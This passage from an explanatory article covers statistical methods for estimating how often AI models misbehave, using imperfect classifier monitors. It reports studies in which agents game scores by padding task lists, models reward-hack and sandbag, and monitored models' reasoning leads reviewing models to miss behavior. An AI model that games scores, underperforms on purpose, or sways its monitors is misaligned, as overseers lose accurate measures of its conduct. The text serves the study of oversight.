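The figure of 19 million assumes that the flagged rate is exact. In a log of one million conversations, the number of false alarms varies by about 195 either way by chance, while the classifier catches only 90 true cases. Even if the developer knew the false-positive rate exactly, the prevalence estimate would still have a margin of error of 0.022 percentage points, about twice the prevalence. With both sources of error included, the log and the set of harmless examples would each need about 39 million conversations.

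Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking Youden's J, which is s − f, before trusting any corrected rate, because dividing by a small J magnifies every error. This check is sensible for catching bad judges, but a high J doesn't make the correction safe for rare behaviors. The running example's classifier has a J of 0.89, higher than any judge in Fiedler's main case study, where J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67 on math and biology questions.

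Fiedler also cites older work in epidemiology showing that the corrected rate can have a larger average error than the raw one. In the running example, this happens with fewer than about 125 harmless labels. With 1,000, the corrected rate is typically off by 0.35 percentage points and the raw rate by 1 point, so the correction helps, but its typical error is still 35 times the true rate.

### The Santa Clara antibody survey

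The best-known failure of this kind happened at a much higher prevalence. In early April 2020, Stanford researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies, and 50 of them (1.5%) tested positive. After adjusting for the test's errors and for demographic differences between the volunteers and the county, they concluded that 2.49% to 4.16% of residents, or 48,000 to 81,000 people, had caught the virus, The Stanford Daily reported. That was 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. It implied that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected, well below the 0.5% to 1% that other researchers had estimated from areas with outbreaks.

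The claim depended on the test's false-positive rate. In earlier trials, the test had come up positive for 2 of 401 samples without antibodies and 103 of 122 samples with them. Two errors in 401 is 0.5%, which would mean about 17 false positives in the survey and a corrected prevalence of 1.2% before demographic weighting. But the exact 95% interval for 2 errors in 401 extends to 1.8%. At that rate, 3,330 people without antibodies would produce about 60 positives, more than the survey found.

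According to Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, the team had misapplied the standard approximation for carrying this uncertainty into the final interval. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, called on the researchers to apologize. Critics also objected to recruiting participants through Facebook ads. Tests were hard to get at the time, and the Petrie-Flom Center (2020) at Harvard noted that people who suspected they had been ill were probably more eager to take part. This could bias the sample in a way that correcting for test errors cannot fix.

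The team released a revision on April 27 with far more data on the test. It had given 16 false positives among 3,324 samples without antibodies, from 13 studies, and had detected antibodies in 130 of 157 samples that contained them. The unweighted prevalence estimate was 1.2%, with an interval of 0.7% to 1.8%. Weighting for demographics raised it to 2.8%, with an interval of 1.3% to 4.7%. The journal version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), kept both estimates but narrowed the weighted interval slightly, to 1.3%–4.2%.

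Pooling 3,324 samples makes the false-positive rate look more certain than it is, because the rate varied widely between studies. Gelman and Vehtari (2022) list the results by study in *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing*. Seven studies, with 2,412 samples in total, had no false positives. The other six had 16 false positives in 912 samples. In four of those six, the false-positive rate was between 2.7% and 6.5%, higher than the survey's overall rate of positive tests. Nobody knew which studies most resembled the conditions in Santa Clara.

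Eran Bendavid and John Ioannidis, who both worked on the survey, later studied the statistical problem. Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2023) warn that large-sample approximations and the conventional bootstrap may not be valid when prevalence is this low. The survey's journal version had used the conventional bootstrap for its weighted interval.

### What a Bayesian version adds

A Bayesian analysis treats the prevalence, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate as three unknowns, each between 0 and 1. It weights each combination of values by its prior probability and by how well it fits both the survey counts and the calibration counts. The prevalence estimate therefore can't be negative, and its uncertainty includes the uncertainty about the false-positive rate without the approximation behind the variance formula.

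The analyst can also let the error rates differ between studies, which seems necessary for the Santa Clara data. In this hierarchical version, each study has its own sensitivity and false-positive rate, drawn from a shared distribution, and a prior controls how widely these rates can vary. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (Gelman, 2020) is the source for the second row of this table, and the other rows come from Gelman and Carpenter. None of the rows includes demographic weighting.

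| Data | Error rates across studies | 95% interval for prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Identical | 0 to 1.8% |
| Revised | Identical | 0.7% to 1.9% |
| Revised | Vary, weak prior | 0 to 16% |
| Revised | Vary, stronger prior | 0.1% to 2.1% |

The upper limit reached 16%, even though only 1.5% of people tested positive, because just three studies had measured sensitivity, with results of 92%, 73% and 71%. Three studies can't show how much sensitivity varies, and the weak prior allowed for the possibility that the test had detected only one infection in ten in Santa Clara. The stronger prior removed that possibility by assuming that a new study's sensitivity would probably fall between 78% and 87%. The median estimate was 1.6% under both priors, so the prior mainly affected the ends of the interval.

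Gelman and Vehtari measured this dependence by slightly strengthening and weakening different parts of the model. With the weak prior on variation, the estimated prevalence was more than eight times as sensitive to the prior on the test's average accuracy as to the survey's count.

Pooling the studies is simpler but not necessarily more objective. Gelman and Carpenter point out that it is equivalent to a prior under which the error rates don't vary between studies, and the data contradict that. They conclude that the survey is compatible with both the original claims and almost no infections. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* cites another reanalysis with a range of 0.27% to 3.21%.

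In Santa Clara, the false-positive rate was probably a bit less than half the prevalence. In the running example it is 100 times the prevalence, and there the prior affects the central estimate too. If sensitivity is treated as known and every prevalence from 0 to 100% gets equal prior weight, the same 10 errors in 1,000 give a median estimate of about 0.2%, or 20 times the true prevalence, with an interval from 0 to about 0.5%. A developer who spread the prior evenly between 0 and 0.1% would get a median of about 0.05%, which is the middle of the prior.

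### When the correction works well

The method works very well for common behaviors. If 10% of conversations contain the behavior, the running example's classifier with 1,000 harmless and 100 bad calibration examples gives a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. Reading 1,100 random conversations instead doubles the margin to 1.8 points.

The next table shows how quickly this advantage disappears. It gives the number of labels needed for a margin of plus or minus half the prevalence, assuming a 1% false-positive rate, a known sensitivity of 90% and a log large enough to make the flagged rate exact.

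| Prevalence | Harmless labels for the correction | Random conversations to read with no classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70 | 290 |
| 1% | 1,900 | 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 190,000 | 15,000 |
| 0.01% | 19 million | 150,000 |

The correction and reading a random sample require the same number of labels when the prevalence is slightly above the false-positive rate. Below that point, each tenfold drop in prevalence multiplies the number of labels needed by 100 for the correction, but only by 10 for the random sample.

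The correction can also work for rare behaviors if the false-positive rate is far below the prevalence. Suppose a better classifier flags 100 conversations in a million, 90 of them correctly, and raises no false alarms on 60,000 known harmless conversations. By the rule of three, its false-positive rate is at most 50 per million. With a sensitivity of 90%, the corrected prevalence is then between 56 and 111 per million, a useful range around the true value of 100.

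Once the number of false alarms is bounded, sensitivity becomes the main problem. OpenAI's grader for lying about tools flagged 206.8 replies per 100,000 from GPT-5.4. If the limit on false alarms from GPT-5.2 also holds for GPT-5.4, at most 65.0 of those were false alarms. The corrected rate is then between 177 and 259 per 100,000 if the grader's sensitivity is 80%, and between 284 and 414 if it is 50%. Without a published sensitivity, readers can't tell which range applies.

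A hundred known bad conversations would remove most of the uncertainty about sensitivity. If the classifier catches 90 of them, its sensitivity is probably between 82% and 95%. But at a prevalence of 0.01%, people would have to read about a million random conversations to find a hundred bad ones. Developers can write or provoke examples instead, but then they have to assume that the classifier catches natural cases equally often. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that when the labeled conversations are a random sample from the log, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen formula in large samples.

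## Estimating from a random audit, with the classifier as an aid

The Rogan-Gladen correction relies on error rates measured on other conversations. A developer can avoid this by drawing the audit sample at random from the log itself. If every conversation has the same chance of selection, the share of the audit that reviewers judge to be bad is an unbiased estimate of the prevalence. The classifier's labels on the rest of the log can then make the estimate more precise, and although a poor classifier may not help, it can't bias the estimate.

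Survey statisticians call this design-based inference. They treat the log as a fixed list in which each conversation either contains the behavior or doesn't, so only the choice of conversations to review is random. Jerzy Neyman developed the approach, and *Paradigms in Statistical Inference for Finite Populations* notes that it requires no assumptions about how the measured quantity is distributed. According to *Sample survey theory and methods*, official statisticians and social scientists adopted it almost universally and recognized that precision depends mainly on sample size and hardly at all on the fraction of the population sampled. An audit of 10,000 conversations is therefore about as informative for a log of 100 million as for a log of one million.

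### From double sampling to prediction-powered inference

In 1938 Neyman published a theory of double sampling, which statisticians now usually call two-phase sampling. A surveyor takes a cheap measurement on a large sample, then measures the expensive quantity of interest on a subsample. In 1970 Aaron Tenenbein adapted the scheme to classification errors. A cheap, error-prone device labels all N units, and an expensive, error-free device labels n of them. Tenenbein worked out the best estimate of the true proportion and the cheapest combination of n and N for a given precision. A developer who uses a language model as the cheap device and human reviewers as the expensive one has the same problem.

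Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) brought the idea to machine learning in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For a simple average, such as a prevalence, their estimator is the same as the difference estimator that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976, as the 2023 paper acknowledges. The paper's main additions were a general method that also covers medians and regression coefficients, and software that accepts predictions from any model. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, compares the formulas and argues that users of the new method should adopt the diagnostics and sampling designs of survey statistics.

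### The estimator, step by step

The developer first runs the classifier on all N conversations and computes the flagged rate q. Reviewers then label n conversations drawn at random. For each of these, the developer subtracts the classifier's label from the human label, counting "bad" as 1 and "harmless" as 0. The difference is +1 for a missed case, −1 for a false alarm and 0 when the two labels agree. Adding the average difference to the flagged rate gives the estimate:

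estimate = q + (missed cases in the audit − false alarms in the audit) / n

The added term is called the rectifier. Across the whole log, the average difference between the true label and the classifier's label is p − q. A random audit estimates this average without bias, so the expected estimate is q + (p − q) = p. This works for any classifier, even one that flags conversations at random. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) uses the same argument to combine opinion polls with AI predictions of how people will answer.

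The variance is approximately

v/n + q(1 − q)/N

where v is the variance of the differences. It equals the share of audited conversations on which the reviewers and classifier disagree, minus the square of the average difference. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the total. The second term is tiny for a large log, so precision depends on how often the reviewers and classifier disagree.

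Suppose a behavior is common, occurring in about 10% of a million conversations, and the running example's classifier flags 9.9% of them. Reviewers audit 1,000 at random:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers say bad | 93 | 11 | 104 |
| Reviewers say harmless | 8 | 888 | 896 |
| Total | 101 | 899 | 1,000 |

The classifier missed 11 cases and raised 8 false alarms, so the correction is 3 in 1,000, or 0.3 percentage points, and the estimate is 9.9% + 0.3% = 10.2%. The differences have a variance of 0.019, which gives a margin of error of about 0.9 points. The human labels alone would give 10.4% with a margin of 1.9 points. Reviewers would have to read more than four times as many conversations to match the smaller margin without the classifier.

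The formula treats the log as a sample of a larger stream of traffic. If the developer only wants to know what happened in this log, the second term disappears and the first shrinks by a factor of 1 − n/N. Mozer points out that an interval for one of these targets may not be valid for the other. The difference is negligible for an audit of 1,000 but can matter for rare behaviors. Someone who read all one million conversations in the running example would count exactly 100 bad ones, but as an estimate of the model's general rate of misbehavior, that count would still have a margin of about 20%.

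### What the guarantee requires

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions behind the method. The audited conversations must be comparable to the rest, which random selection ensures as long as reviewers label everything they draw. If reviewers skip the longest conversations and the AI misbehaves more often in those, every estimate from the audit will be biased, including the one that doesn't use the classifier. The classifier must also have run on the whole log.

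The third assumption, that the classifier was developed without using the audit that corrects it, is easier to violate by accident. Song and colleagues show with housing data that reusing training data for correction, which they call double-dipping, makes intervals too narrow, because the classifier makes unusually few mistakes on examples it was trained on. Rewriting a classifier's instructions after reading the audit could have the same effect. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) studies the same kind of overlap in survey sampling. The standard remedy is to split the audit so that no conversation is used both to train the classifier and to correct it.

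Mozer adds that companies often update language models without notice. If one version labels the audit and a later version labels the log, the correction applies to the wrong classifier.

Comparing two models requires a separate audit of each. Suppose a developer audits a mixture of conversations from an old and a new model, computes one average correction and adds it to both flagged rates. The correction cancels when the two rates are subtracted, which leaves the raw difference in flagged rates. Mozer shows this for experiments with a treatment and a control group, where the bias equals the difference between the classifier's average errors in the two groups. Correcting each group from its own audit reduces this bias, but reading more conversations for a shared correction doesn't.

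### How much weight to give the classifier

The basic estimator takes every flag at face value before correcting it. If the classifier is poor, this adds more noise than it removes. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, introduced a weight λ that controls how much the classifier contributes:

estimate = h + λ × (q − a)

Here h is the share of the audit that reviewers label bad, and a is the share of the same audit that the classifier flags. If the classifier flags a larger share of the audit than of the whole log, the audit probably also contains too many bad conversations, so the formula lowers the estimate. A weight of 1 gives the basic estimator, and a weight of 0 gives the estimate from human labels alone. The estimate is unbiased for any weight chosen in advance.

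The weight with the smallest variance is

λ* = Cov(human label, classifier label) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(classifier label)]

When labels are yes-or-no and the log is much larger than the audit, this weight is the share of bad conversations among flagged ones minus the share among unflagged ones. For a rare behavior, it almost equals the classifier's precision. The estimated weight is 0.91 in the example with 10% prevalence and 0.0089 in the running example, where an extra flag therefore counts as less than a hundredth of a case.

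In practice, the developer estimates the weight from the audit. With a large enough audit, the resulting estimate is never less precise than one from human labels alone. The basic estimator, which uses a weight of 1, can be less precise. For a rare behavior and an audit that covers little of the log, a formula in Song and colleagues' paper implies that this happens whenever the classifier's precision is below about 50%, and the classifier in the running example has a precision of only 0.9%.

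### The R-squared rule

With the best weight and a large log, the variance is

p(1 − p) × (1 − R²) / n

where R² is the squared correlation between the human and classifier labels. Since human labels alone have a variance of p(1 − p)/n, the classifier reduces the number of audits needed by a share equal to R². Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, recommend this as a rule of thumb for planning studies. An R² of 0.5 halves the reading.

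They tested it on three biomedical datasets. To detect a 10-point difference between the shares of two types of pancreatic cell, a study would need 785 human labels without a classifier. A classifier based on a single gene, with an R² of 0.97, reduced this to 325. The rule predicts a much larger reduction, but it assumes that the unlabeled pool is far larger than the labeled set, and this pool had only 500 cells. In their simulations, a pool 10 to 20 times the size of the labeled set gave most of the benefit. For average blood pressure, the best model had an R² of 0.26 and reduced the number of patients needed from 187 to 142.

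In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) use squared correlations to rank automatic scores for machine translation. Squaring removes the sign, so a score that tends to be high when human ratings are low is as useful as one that agrees with them.

The R-squared rule also describes a limit on precision. For yes-or-no labels, Chen and colleagues showed in their study of noisy judges that no method using the same random audit and classifier labels can be more precise in large samples than the best-weighted version of PPI++.

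### Comparison with the Rogan-Gladen correction

The same study compared the two families of estimator. It simulated datasets of 2,000 items with true rates from 10% to 90%, judges with sensitivity and specificity between 60% and 80%, and human labels on 1%, 5% or 10% of the items. It repeated each setting 1,000 times. PPI++ typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than the basic prediction-powered estimator. When the judge was right only 60% of the time, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

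The study also used real votes from Chatbot Arena. It compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using 414 to 494 human votes per pair, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, and a random 10% of the votes for calibration. These are the results over 1,000 random splits, with 90% intervals:

| Method | Average interval width, percentage points | How often the interval contained the true win rate |
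|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 | Close to 90% |
| Basic prediction-powered | 35 to 44 | Slightly above 90% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76 to 96 | 100% |

An interval 96 points wide covers almost every possible win rate. But in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the intervals for the judges' uncorrected rates never contained the true win rate.

Much of the gap comes from these judges' low accuracy. For a judge that is right 60% of the time, s − f is only 0.2, compared with 0.89 for the running example's classifier. With that classifier, a prevalence of 10% and 1,000 random audits, the margins would be 0.93 percentage points for Rogan-Gladen, 0.85 for the basic prediction-powered estimator and 0.83 for PPI++, so the choice of estimator hardly matters.

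Unlike prediction-powered inference, Rogan-Gladen can use labeled examples from elsewhere. The comparison also leaves out this advantage, because it gives both methods the same random audit.

### Why the savings disappear for rare behaviors

In the running example, R² is about 0.008. Estimating the prevalence to within half its value takes about 153,600 random audits without the classifier and 152,400 with it, a reduction of less than 1%.

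For rare behaviors, R² is approximately sensitivity times precision (here, 0.9 × 0.009), so it falls with precision as a behavior becomes rarer. The next table applies the same classifier to behaviors of different prevalence. The last two columns show how many audits it takes to estimate the rate as precisely as 100 audits would without a classifier.

| Prevalence | Classifier's precision | Audits needed, weight of 1 | Audits needed, best weight |
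|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 21 | 20 |
| 30% | 97.5% | 17 | 17 |
| 10% | 90.9% | 21 | 20 |
| 1% | 47.6% | 109 | 58 |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 1,000 | 93 |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 9,900 | 99 |

Published demonstrations mostly involve common outcomes, like those at the top of this table. The original paper's best-known example estimates the share of galaxies with spiral arms and tests whether it exceeds 20%. The test needed 189 labels with predictions and 449 without. The power analysis simulated a prevalence of 30% for its basic test with yes-or-no outcomes, and the two cell types in its most successful application made up 52% and 48% of the cells. No true rate in the judge study was below 10%. A developer who expects similar savings when counting a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will plan far too small an audit.

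The power analysis has one application with a fairly rare outcome, melanoma in 1.8% of skin images. Without a classifier, a study would need 1,334 confirmed diagnoses to detect a change of one percentage point. Three classifiers with AUROCs of 0.72, 0.79 and 0.83 reduced this to 1,299, 1,310 and 1,296 respectively. Each reduction was less than 3%, and the classifier with an AUROC of 0.79 reduced the number less than the one with 0.72. All three had an R² below 0.05.

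Some of the loss comes from the threshold. With the bell-shaped scores described earlier, an engineer could raise the threshold until half of the flags are correct. The classifier would then catch only 36 of the 100 bad conversations, but R² would rise to about 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18. The threshold that finds the most misbehavior is therefore a poor choice for this estimator.

A better option is to use the score to estimate the probability that each conversation is bad, rather than to assign a yes-or-no label. Chen and colleagues' theory of noisy judges shows that this is the most efficient use of a score. With the same bell curves and exact probabilities, R² would be about 0.25, and reviewers would still have to read about 115,000 conversations.

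These figures are for uniform audits, in which every conversation is equally likely to be selected. Most of the conversations read in such an audit are almost certainly harmless, so sampling at different rates according to the classifier's score can save far more reading.

### When the interval itself fails

The usual interval assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve around the true value and that the audit gives a good measure of its spread. Both assumptions fail when the audit contains few true cases. If the audit happens to miss the rare cases, the estimate is too low and the estimated variance is too small, which makes the interval too narrow.

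With 10,000 random audits in the running example, there is a 37% chance that reviewers find no bad conversations. Every human label is then zero, so PPI++ estimates a weight of zero and returns a prevalence of zero with a zero-width interval. A nominal 95% interval can therefore contain the true prevalence at most 63% of the time. Fixing the weight at 1 avoids this, but the typical margin is then 0.2 percentage points, about 20 times the prevalence.

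Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, observed a milder version of this problem in credit card data with 223 frauds among 142,404 transactions. They audited 2.5% of the transactions, which would include about 5.6 frauds on average under uniform sampling, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.1% of the time, both for prediction-powered inference and for uniform sampling without predictions. For three methods that used the model's predictions to choose audits adaptively, the intervals contained it only 63% to 82% of the time. Wu and colleagues suspect that the bell-curve approximation is unreliable with so few frauds in the audit. Adaptive selection may have made this worse, because the model gave 39 of the frauds a predicted fraud probability below 1%, which can leave them with a low chance of being audited. Fraud was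 also about 16 times as common in this dataset as misbehavior is in the running example, where a uniform audit would need about 56,000 conversations to include 5.6 cases on average.

A better classifier makes this problem harder to notice. The classifier from the previous section that flags 100 conversations in a million, 90 of them correctly, has an R² of 0.81. By the rule, about 29,000 audits should be enough to estimate the prevalence to within half its value. But the reviewers and the classifier disagree on only 20 conversations in the whole log, 10 missed cases and 10 false alarms, and an audit of 29,000 has about a 56% chance of including none of them.

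In that case the basic estimate is just the classifier's flagged rate, with no correction or allowance for classification error. By the rule of three, finding no missed cases in 29,000 audited samples is still consistent with up to about 103 missed cases per million, which would double the estimate. The R-squared rule correctly describes the estimator's average precision here, but a single audit can't confirm that precision.

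One partial remedy is to use intervals that don't rely on the bell curve, which Angelopoulos and colleagues' original paper includes. Another is to compute the intervals on a log-odds scale, as the judge study does. This keeps them between 0 and 1, but it fails when the estimate is zero, because the log-odds of zero are undefined. When a uniform audit contains only a handful of true cases, the exact Clopper-Pearson interval from the human labels alone is safer. With the running example's classifier, using that interval gives up a saving of less than 1%.

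## Do a classifier's error rates hold in live traffic?

A random audit measures a classifier's mistakes on the developer's log of live traffic. The Rogan-Gladen correction takes its error rates from a labeled test set, so it gives the right answer only if the classifier has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate on live traffic.

A difference in prevalence alone doesn't change a classifier's error rates, because sensitivity depends only on the bad conversations and the false-positive rate only on the harmless ones. But the rates can change if either kind of conversation looks different in live traffic.

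### Prior shift and covariate shift

In the favorable case, called prior shift, the prevalence changes but bad and harmless conversations each look the same as before. Suppose a developer tests the running example's classifier on 500 bad and 500 harmless conversations, and it flags 450 of the bad ones and 5 of the harmless ones. Its precision is 98.9% on the test set but only 0.9% on the live log. Its sensitivity and false-positive rate haven't changed, so the correction still gives the true prevalence.

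In covariate shift, the mix of conversations changes, but the chance that a given kind of conversation is bad stays the same. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless chats and 3% of harmless coding sessions. On a test set that is 80% chats and 20% coding, its false-positive rate is 1%. If live traffic is 60% chats and 40% coding, the rate rises to 1.5%, even though the classifier's error rate on each kind is unchanged. With a true prevalence of 0.01% for both kinds, the flagged rate is 1.509%. A developer who still assumes a 1% false-positive rate gets a corrected prevalence of 0.57%, 57 times the true value.

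The developer can fix this by measuring the false-positive rate separately for chats and coding sessions and weighting each rate by that group's share of live traffic. But this requires test examples of every kind of conversation in the log, and it fails if the errors depend on something nobody recorded.

A change in the mix of bad conversations causes a smaller error. If the classifier catches 95% of blatant cases and 40% of subtle ones, its sensitivity is 89.5% on a test set where 90% of the cases are blatant, but 56.5% on a log where only 30% are. Correcting the log's prevalence with the test-set sensitivity leaves the estimate about 37% too low, which is small compared with a factor of 57.

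Rarity can also change error rates directly, at least for people. In an experiment that the writer Vivian Voss describes, Jeremy Wolfe showed trained observers the same images and varied only how often the target appeared. They missed about 7% of targets when targets were common and 30% or more when they were rare. This can't happen to a classifier that scores each conversation separately with fixed instructions, but it might happen to one that compares several conversations at once. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) cites a benchmark in which language models compared several transcripts at once, and the ratio of harmless to bad transcripts substantially affected how well they detected cheating.

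### Test cases and natural cases

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 examples of misbehavior, each paired with a harmless response to the same request. The examples cover safety violations (such as insecure code), sycophancy (adopting a wrong answer that the prompt suggests), and specification gaming (satisfying the grader without doing the task). Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates, with a correlation of −0.54.

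These are the results for four of the monitors when they had to answer only yes or no. Each cell gives the share of bad examples missed, then the share of harmless ones flagged:

| Monitor | Safety violations | Sycophancy | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49%, 29% | 29%, 25% | 18%, 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1%, 47% | 33%, 21% | 10%, 65% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6%, 40% | 24%, 18% | 21%, 55% |
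| Qwen3-14B | 14%, 52% | 49%, 14% | 38%, 47% |

The sensitivity of these monitors varies with the type of misbehavior and the instructions they are given, so a developer can't put a single value for each monitor into a formula. DeepSeek-V3 misses almost no safety violations but a third of sycophancy cases, while GPT-4o-mini does worst on safety violations. When Yang and colleagues asked Gemini-2.5-Flash to quote evidence for its verdicts, its overall miss rate fell from 15% to 7% and its false-alarm rate rose from 36% to 58%.

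Training a monitor on known misbehavior can widen these gaps. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to recognize insecure code, its miss rate fell from 14.8% to 0.3% on that task but rose from 43.3% to 89.9% on specification gaming in code. A developer who used the sensitivity measured on insecure code to correct a count of specification gaming would understate the true number of cases by a factor of about ten.

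The benchmark's rates don't describe live traffic either. Yang and colleagues added cues to the prompts that hinted at a loophole, because it is often impossible to tell whether a natural failure is specification gaming or incompetence. They acknowledge that this makes the cases less natural. Many of the harmless examples are also unusually difficult to classify, because they answer the same prompts. If Gemini-2.5-Flash flagged 1% of a live log, its false-positive rate there could be at most about 1%, but correcting for the benchmark's error rates would give an impossible prevalence of −71%. Yang and colleagues also tested mostly cheap models, and the best current ones may do much better.

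Other researchers have found the same gap between provoked and natural cases. Kezendirane cites work in which monitors trained on cheating that researchers had prompted often failed to detect cheating that models had learned during training.

Kezendirane's study includes a small test of whether monitors catch a kind of cheating that their instructions don't name. An AI agent had to reconcile a list of orders with delivery records, and it could see a score equal to the share of listed orders it had marked complete. The monitors' instructions named two ways to cheat, removing unfinished orders from the list and marking an order complete without evidence. In 25 scripted runs, the agent instead padded the list with extra orders that it could easily complete. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had caught all ten scripted examples of the two named methods. It flagged none of the 25 padded runs, even with instructions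 that defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress, though most of its explanations mentioned the extra orders. A much weaker monitor, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged all 25 when given the full action log, but every explanation described something that hadn't happened.

### Harmless traffic that resembles the behavior

An agent that cheats and an agent that makes honest mistakes can end up with the same inflated score. Honest failures are also far more common than cheating, so they are likely to supply many of a monitor's false alarms. Kezendirane labeled each run by replaying it, undoing the suspected manipulation in the final state and checking whether the score fell. A first batch of 60 runs by a Llama 3.1 8B agent contained 14 attempts to cheat and 35 honest failures:

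| Monitor | Cheating attempts caught | Honest failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, broad definition of manipulation | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, checklist of two forbidden actions | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, broad definition | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Simple program that checks for the two actions | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

Gemini is clearly better than Llama at separating the two groups, but the samples are far too small to use for correcting a rate. Gemini's false-positive rate on honest failures could be anywhere from about 1% to 15%, and its sensitivity from 39% to 84%.

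The most telling result on transfer comes from a later batch, in which Kezendirane ran the Llama monitor with the same broad definition on 300 runs by a different agent, Llama 3.2 3B, on a revised version of the task. In the first batch, the monitor had flagged none of the 43 honest runs it judged, including both failures and successes. By the rule of three, a developer would have concluded that its false-positive rate was below about 7%. In the second batch, it flagged 77 of 275 honest runs, or 28%. The agent and the task changed together, so either could be the cause. The honest failures also differed in kind, since in nearly all of those in the second batch the agent had done the work correctly but forgotten to mark it complete.

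In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested five AI auditors, including GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, on MALT, a more realistic collection of logs in which frontier models attempt software and research tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built MALT and had people label some of the logs for misbehavior. With thresholds set to give a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking (cheating on a task's scoring) and around 80% of the sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The 80% may not apply to a model that sandbags unprompted, because the sandbagging cases are mostly synthetic. Researchers typically told a model to sabotage the task, then deleted the instruction from its reasoning.

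OpenTools' news summary *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. That precision depends on how common misbehavior was among the cases counted. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a classifier with 98% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate would produce about a million false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

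Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors aren't yet good enough for uses that require catching nearly every case, but look extremely useful for estimating prevalence. The second conclusion seems right for common behaviors. Suppose 3% of runs contain reward hacking and the false-positive rate in live traffic is 6% rather than the expected 5%. The corrected prevalence is then 4.0%, which is wrong but still usable. If the true prevalence is 0.01%, the same error gives a corrected prevalence of 1.09%, which is 109 times the true value.

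### New models and longer transcripts

A classifier's error rates can change with each new model, even if the classifier stays the same, because it reads what the model writes. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) describes an extreme case from an Anthropic incident report. An automated review of more than 140,000 transcripts missed the target behavior because Claude's reasoning had led the reviewing model to treat the environment as a simulation. The reviewing model flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when it saw that reasoning and about 50% when it saw only the tool calls and their results.

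METR had a similar problem when it investigated a swarm of OpenAI's agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It relied on AI to read about 1,300 transcripts. According to the warnings that Hall and Thompson quote, GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

A model whose reasoning is more persuasive to the classifier could have a lower flagged rate without behaving any better. Hiding the reasoning from the classifier isn't a general solution, because some behaviors show up mainly there. When Sheahan and Carroll removed the reasoning, their forecasts for concealed uncertainty became much worse.

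A monitor's miss rate also depends on transcript length. Kezendirane cites a study by Martin and Roger in which frontier monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. A monitor validated on short transcripts will therefore probably have a higher miss rate on day-long agent sessions.

### Measuring one classifier against another

Labeling by hand is slow, so developers sometimes use a stronger classifier as the reference. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) do this in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* to test a method that Anthropic uses to find misuse by users, rather than misbehavior by the model. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to state whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused. This takes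 little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier. They equal sensitivity only if that classifier finds every harmful conversation and flags nothing else. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations, and the stronger classifier flags 700 of them and no harmless ones. Self-assessment catches 78% of those 700, or 546. Its sensitivity could then be anywhere from 55%, if it misses all of the other 300, to 85%, if it catches them all.

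The low end is a serious possibility because both classifiers are language models reading the same text, so a request disguised well enough may get past both. Nobody can count these requests by comparing the two sets of flags, since neither set contains them.

The comparison can also make self-assessment look worse than it is. If self-assessment flags a harmful conversation that the stronger classifier missed, the comparison counts that as a false alarm. This probably happens in practice, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

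### Verification bias

The same problem arises when human reviewers read only what the classifier flagged. Medical researchers call this verification bias. It occurs when doctors give a definitive examination only to patients with a positive screening test. The examinations show how many positive results were correct, but not how many sick patients the test missed.

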